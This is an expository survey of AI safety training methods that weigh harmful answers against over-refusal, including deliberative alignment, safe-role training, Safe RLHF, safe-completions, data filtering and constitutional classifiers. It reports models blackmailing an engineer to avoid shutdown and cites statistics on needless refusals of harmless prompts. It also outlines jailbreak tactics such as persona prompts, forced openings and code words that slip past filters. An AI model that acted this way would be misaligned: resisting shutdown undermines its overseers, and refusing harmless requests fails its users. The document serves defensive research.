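### Teaching reasons instead of verdicts

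OpenAI had already built explanations into the training of its reasoning models in 2024, using a method described in *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan et al., 2024). The researchers gave a model the text of the relevant safety rules along with each prompt and collected answers in which its chain of thought applied those rules. A second model, which also saw the rules, filtered out poor examples. Next, the researchers removed the rules from the prompts and trained the model on the remaining examples, so that it learned to recall the rules without being shown them. They then used reinforcement learning with a grader that saw the rules and the answer but not the chain of thought.

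Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers, which states part of what counts as harmful explicitly. OpenAI's o1, trained this way, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. Since o1 was also a stronger model in other respects, the comparison doesn't show how much the rules contributed.

Anthropic later measured how far different kinds of training carry over to new situations. An earlier study had put models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this behaviour out of older Claude models. Blackmail by an AI agent is a different failure from answering a dangerous question, but preventing either depends on whether what a model learns in one situation applies in another.

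Showing the model good behaviour in similar dilemmas reduced the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%. When the same answers included the ethical reasoning behind them, the rate fell to 3%, according to clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*. Reasons also had a larger effect than examples in the jailbreak experiment.

The researchers also tried training conversations that looked nothing like the test. In them, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, so the model never faces the dilemma itself. The blog ice-ice-bear (2026) reports that about 3 million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour as much as 85 million tokens of cases written to resemble the test. The advice data also improved results on a separate automated audit of the model's behaviour, while the cases resembling the test did not.

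Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same weakness. Anthropic had trained it on cases like those in the blackmail test, where it almost never blackmailed anyone. A developer who looked only at that test would have thought the problem was solved, but the model still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models did.

Other indirect training material also helped. Anthropic reports, in a passage quoted by the link blog skybrian-links, that documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why), combined with stories about AIs that behave well, cut misbehaviour by more than a factor of three. None of these figures measure whether the training also made the models more reluctant to help with ordinary requests.

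Anthropic's later experience was less encouraging. Jack Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the finding by Kutasov and colleagues that some kinds of training carry over much better than others. Before believing that a repair has worked, a developer therefore needs to audit the model in situations unlike the training data.

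### Training a safe character

A persona can weaken a model's refusals, so researchers have also tried training models to adopt a persona that strengthens them. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) had a language model invent an honest, kind and competent character. The same model then answered, as that character, about 600 questions from personality tests and a survey of social values. It also turned the questions into everyday situations, such as meeting the neighbours after moving house, and answered those.

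The researchers added 240 refusals of jailbreaks and fine-tuned other models on the combined data, without mentioning the character in the training prompts. For comparison, they trained the same models on ordinary conversations plus refusals of the same 240 jailbreaks. The two sets were almost equal in length.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, starting from the pretrained version. The public jailbreak prompts include some that use personas to get the model to ignore its rules. The forced opening exploits the shallow safety training described earlier.

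| Test | Before training | Ordinary refusal training | Safe-role training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to public jailbreak prompts | 66.6% | 30.1% | 13.7% |
| Harmful answers after a forced opening | 70.4% | 42.6% | 16.5% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts answered in full | not reported | 30.0% | 54.0% |

Safe-role training was better on all three tests. But a model that fully answers only 54% of harmless prompts would still greatly annoy its users. Pang and colleagues left out the pretrained model's figure because that model already answered most of these prompts. Both kinds of training therefore made over-refusal much worse.

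Including the everyday situations strongly affected how often the model answered harmless prompts. Without them, refusals made up a larger share of the data, and Gemma 2 2B answered 9.6% of the harmless prompts in full while giving harmful answers 0.7% of the time on the standard safety tests. With them, it answered 42.0% of the harmless prompts in full and gave harmful answers 1.8% of the time.

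The gains were less consistent for models that already had safety training. After a forced opening, Qwen3 4B Instruct gave harmful answers 2.0% of the time before the new training, 1.9% after safe-role training and 6.7% after ordinary refusal training. For Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, safe-role training increased the rate from 22.5% to 28.6%. The researchers suspect that these models already have a settled character, which the new one has to displace. Adding a safe role to a finished chatbot may therefore weaken its existing protection.

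Training the character into the model also worked better than describing it in the prompt. On a 4-billion-parameter model, the prompt description reduced harmful answers after a forced opening from 24.7% to 16.7%, while training reduced them to 5.0%. The trained character doesn't depend on an instruction that the attacker's text could counteract.

### Separating safety from helpfulness

Ordinary preference training combines safety and helpfulness into a single score, so a dangerous answer can still score well if it is very useful. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) instead asked crowdworkers to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to label each answer safe or unsafe. The workers agreed 69% of the time about helpfulness and 67% about safety, compared with 62% when they made one combined judgment.

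The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the safety rankings and labels. The Bradley–Terry formula sets no natural boundary between harmless and harmful scores, so they added one. They imagined an answer exactly on the boundary, with a cost of 0, and trained the model so that

P(answer is more harmful than the boundary) = σ(C)

where C is the answer's cost. Harmful answers should therefore get positive costs and harmless ones negative costs.

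The policy then maximises

(average reward) − μ × (average cost + d)

Here d sets how strict the limit is. The weight μ rises during training when the average cost is too high and falls when the policy is safe enough. The researchers also tried seven fixed weights. The high and low ones improved one goal but worsened the other, and the moderate ones gave a worse balance than the changing weight.

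Researchers applied the method three times to Alpaca 7B, a small open model from 2023. Before the second and third rounds, they attacked the current model and added the prompts that worked to the training set. On the evaluation set, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's.

Helpfulness also improved, with the final model's rating rising by 364 Elo points in comparisons by human judges. A lead of that size normally means winning about 89% of comparisons. This is good evidence that the model didn't refuse everything. But Dai and colleagues did not report a separate test on harmless prompts that look dangerous, and some of the evaluation prompts came from the same red-teaming rounds as the training prompts.

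A cost model can also misjudge harm. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) found in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the Safe RLHF cost model reacted to alarming words even in harmless answers. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the answer is that the character can't realistically do it without a tool and should call a locksmith. The cost model rated this answer 0.80, where 1 is most harmful. It gave 0.70 to a refusal that described social engineering (tricking people into giving up information) as dangerous and unethical. A policy trained against such scores could learn to avoid alarming words rather than harm, and even to avoid explaining its refusals.

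These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the cost model fails. Pandit and colleagues trained a replacement on a simpler rule, under which an answer is unsafe if someone could misuse the information in it, whatever the user intends. Annotators don't have to guess at motives, but the rule disadvantages people with good ones, such as an administrator who wants to know how attackers break into servers to keep them out.

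### A guarantee about the average

Dai and colleagues first required every answer to have a cost, their measure of harmfulness, of at most 0. They then applied the limit to the average cost instead, because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee anything about every possible answer. The method trained the model toward this limit but did not guarantee that the finished model would meet it.

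Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a test for this. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some data aside before training. It trains a candidate model under a stricter limit than the developer needs, then measures the cost of m answers on the data set aside. If the average of these costs is c and their standard deviation is s, the method calculates

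c + t × s / √m

where t comes from the Student's t distribution and depends on the chosen confidence. The result is an upper limit for the candidate's true average cost. The method returns the candidate if this limit is at or below a threshold τ, and otherwise returns no model.

Suppose the threshold is 0, the measured average is −0.2 and the standard deviation is 5. With 4,000 answers and 90% confidence, the upper limit is about −0.1, so the candidate passes. With 100 answers, the limit is about +0.4, so the method returns nothing, even though the candidate's true average may be below the threshold.

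The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the method returns either no model or one whose true average cost is at most τ. "Cost" here means the learned cost model's score. The theorem assumes that the measured average follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for large samples, and that the prompts in use come from the same distribution as those in the test. With δ at 0.1, a run has at most a 10% chance of returning a model whose average cost exceeds τ, but more than 10% of a returned model's answers could still be unsafe.

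This method comes closest to establishing average completeness. If the cost model gave 1 to every harmful answer and 0 to every other, the average cost would equal the average of h(x), and the method would establish average completeness at a bound of τ with confidence 1 − δ. But the actual costs can be any positive or negative number, so very safe answers can cancel out harmful ones. If 95% of answers cost −2 and 5% cost +10, the average is −1.4, and the model passes at a threshold of 0 even though one answer in 20 is harmful.

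The guarantee does not establish how completely the training prevents harmful outputs in the worst case. Chittepu and colleagues note that it can weaken when users rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection, because those prompts no longer resemble the ones used in the test.

In 30 runs on a small model with δ at 0.1, the method never returned an unsafe model by the cost model's standard. By the formula for clean results in the previous section, 30 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%, which is the rate the theorem permits. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged the method's answers more helpful than Safe RLHF's 55% of the time and less helpful 30% of the time. Again, there was no specific test for over-refusal.

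### How preference training produces needless refusals

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, measured both safety and over-refusal. They took the pretrained versions of eight open models, taught them to follow instructions, and then trained each on the same safety preferences with several methods. Direct preference optimization and a variant that also uses safety labels made the models much safer, but also made them refuse more harmless prompts and write worse answers. A third method, identity preference optimization, caused little over-refusal but did little for safety.

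Part of the problem may be that these methods reward making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, which can happen even while both become less likely. Suppose each answer starts at 10%. If the preferred answer falls to 5% and the rejected one to 0.1%, the preferred answer is now 50 times as likely as the other, and the method rewards this change. But almost 15 percentage points of probability have moved from these two answers to others that no rater compared. Some of those may be refusals or poorly written text.

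Cherednichenko and Klypa's own method, Suan, adds a penalty for moving either answer far from its original probability. It came close to direct preference optimization in safety while refusing fewer harmless prompts and maintaining answer quality. The comparison somewhat favours Suan, because they tuned its settings but used the published defaults for the other methods. They leave a fuller test against jailbreaks to future work.

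If the result holds up, some over-refusal is a side effect of the training formula, and a developer can remove it without making harmful answers more common.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

Refusal training teaches the model to sort requests into those it should answer and those it shouldn't. That is difficult when a nurse and a poisoner can send the same message. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's alternative for GPT-5, which was to judge the model's answer instead of the request. The model may answer any request as helpfully as it can, as long as the answer stays within the safety rules.

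In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score. For example, if a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous together, instructions for producing a toxic gas might get 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might get 0.2 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.2. A list of products to keep apart, with a warning about symptoms, might get 0.8 and 1, for a reward of 0.8. The model learns to give the third answer, which is also the right one for nearly everyone who asks.

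Under this scheme, the model's response depends less on the user's apparent motives, so a false claim about the user's profession or a fictional framing should have less effect.

OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3, an earlier reasoning model trained to refuse harmful requests. On questions with both harmless and harmful uses, GPT-5 was safer and more helpful, and its failures were less serious. The models differed in more than their safety training, but OpenAI also found the improvement in a more controlled comparison.

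The approach still depends on the grader recognising harm. If the grader misses a danger and gives a safety score of 1, the most detailed version of the dangerous answer earns the highest reward. Someone can also ask several questions whose answers are each acceptable, then combine the answers into something harmful.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

All of these repairs leave harmful knowledge in the model and train it not to reveal that knowledge. Developers can instead keep the knowledge out by filtering the pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after filtering out text related to biological weapons. The filtering used less than 1% of the total training compute, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

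The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on dangerous biology texts. The models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. In the experiment by Qi and colleagues described earlier, six steps of fine-tuning undid a Llama model's safety training. Filtering therefore makes the safeguard hard to undo even when anyone can download the weights, which refusal training has not achieved.

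A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information in its prompt, so a user who supplies a technical paper, or a search tool that finds one, can provide what the filtering removed. Filtering also affects legitimate users differently from over-refusal. A biologist with a legitimate question gets an ignorant answer, and rewording the question or proving their identity will not improve it.

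Results have been weaker for frontier models. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. That is still far above its predecessor's 33%, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026).

Much of the difference may come from the subject matter. Making a pathogen requires particular facts that a filter can screen for, while breaking into a computer draws on the same skills as writing and repairing software. A developer could remove those skills only by making the model bad at programming. Other harms, such as insults, require hardly any special knowledge that could be removed, because a model that can write ordinary messages can also write insulting ones.

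### Filtering prompts and answers

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and screen its inputs and outputs, as Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic did in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They started with a list of permitted and forbidden content, which allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. They used language models to turn the list into a large set of example conversations, including translations and known jailbreak styles. They then trained one classifier on these conversations to check prompts and another to check answers. The answer classifier runs while the model is writing and can stop an answer partway through.

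Red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version without finding a universal jailbreak, but it refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The improved version reduced the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

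Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration of the system. Four of 339 participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The system was difficult but not impossible to beat, which is the kind of result cost completeness describes.

Its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), addresses answers that look harmless on their own. For instance, an attacker can ask the model to replace dangerous terms with code words so that a filter that checks only the answer won't flag it. The new classifier checks the prompt and the answer together.

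Running the larger classifier on every conversation would take a lot of compute, so a much smaller check first reads the model's internal activations and passes on only suspicious conversations. Together they use about a fortieth of the compute that the larger classifier would need for all traffic, and they refuse 0.05% of ordinary requests. More than 1,700 hours of red-teaming produced no universal jailbreak.

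Reading the activations also partly answers the objection that a filter weaker than its model can be fooled by requests that only the model can decode. Once the model decodes such a request, the activations should contain some trace of it. The theorems about filters still apply, though, and an attacker might find a request whose trace the lightweight check misses.

Filters help most when they fail on different inputs from the model. Suppose an attack gets past trained refusal 10% of the time and past the filter 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, the attack gets past both 0.5% of the time. But if every prompt the filter misses also gets past the model, the combined rate is 5%. Developers therefore have to measure the two together. Training both on the same examples makes shared failures more likely.

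Anthropic's classifiers mainly target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company can list fairly precisely what it wants to block in this area, and most people would agree with the list. Nobody has a comparable list for cruel jokes, bad medical advice or questions about self-harm, so developers still rely largely on the judgment the model learned in training to handle them.
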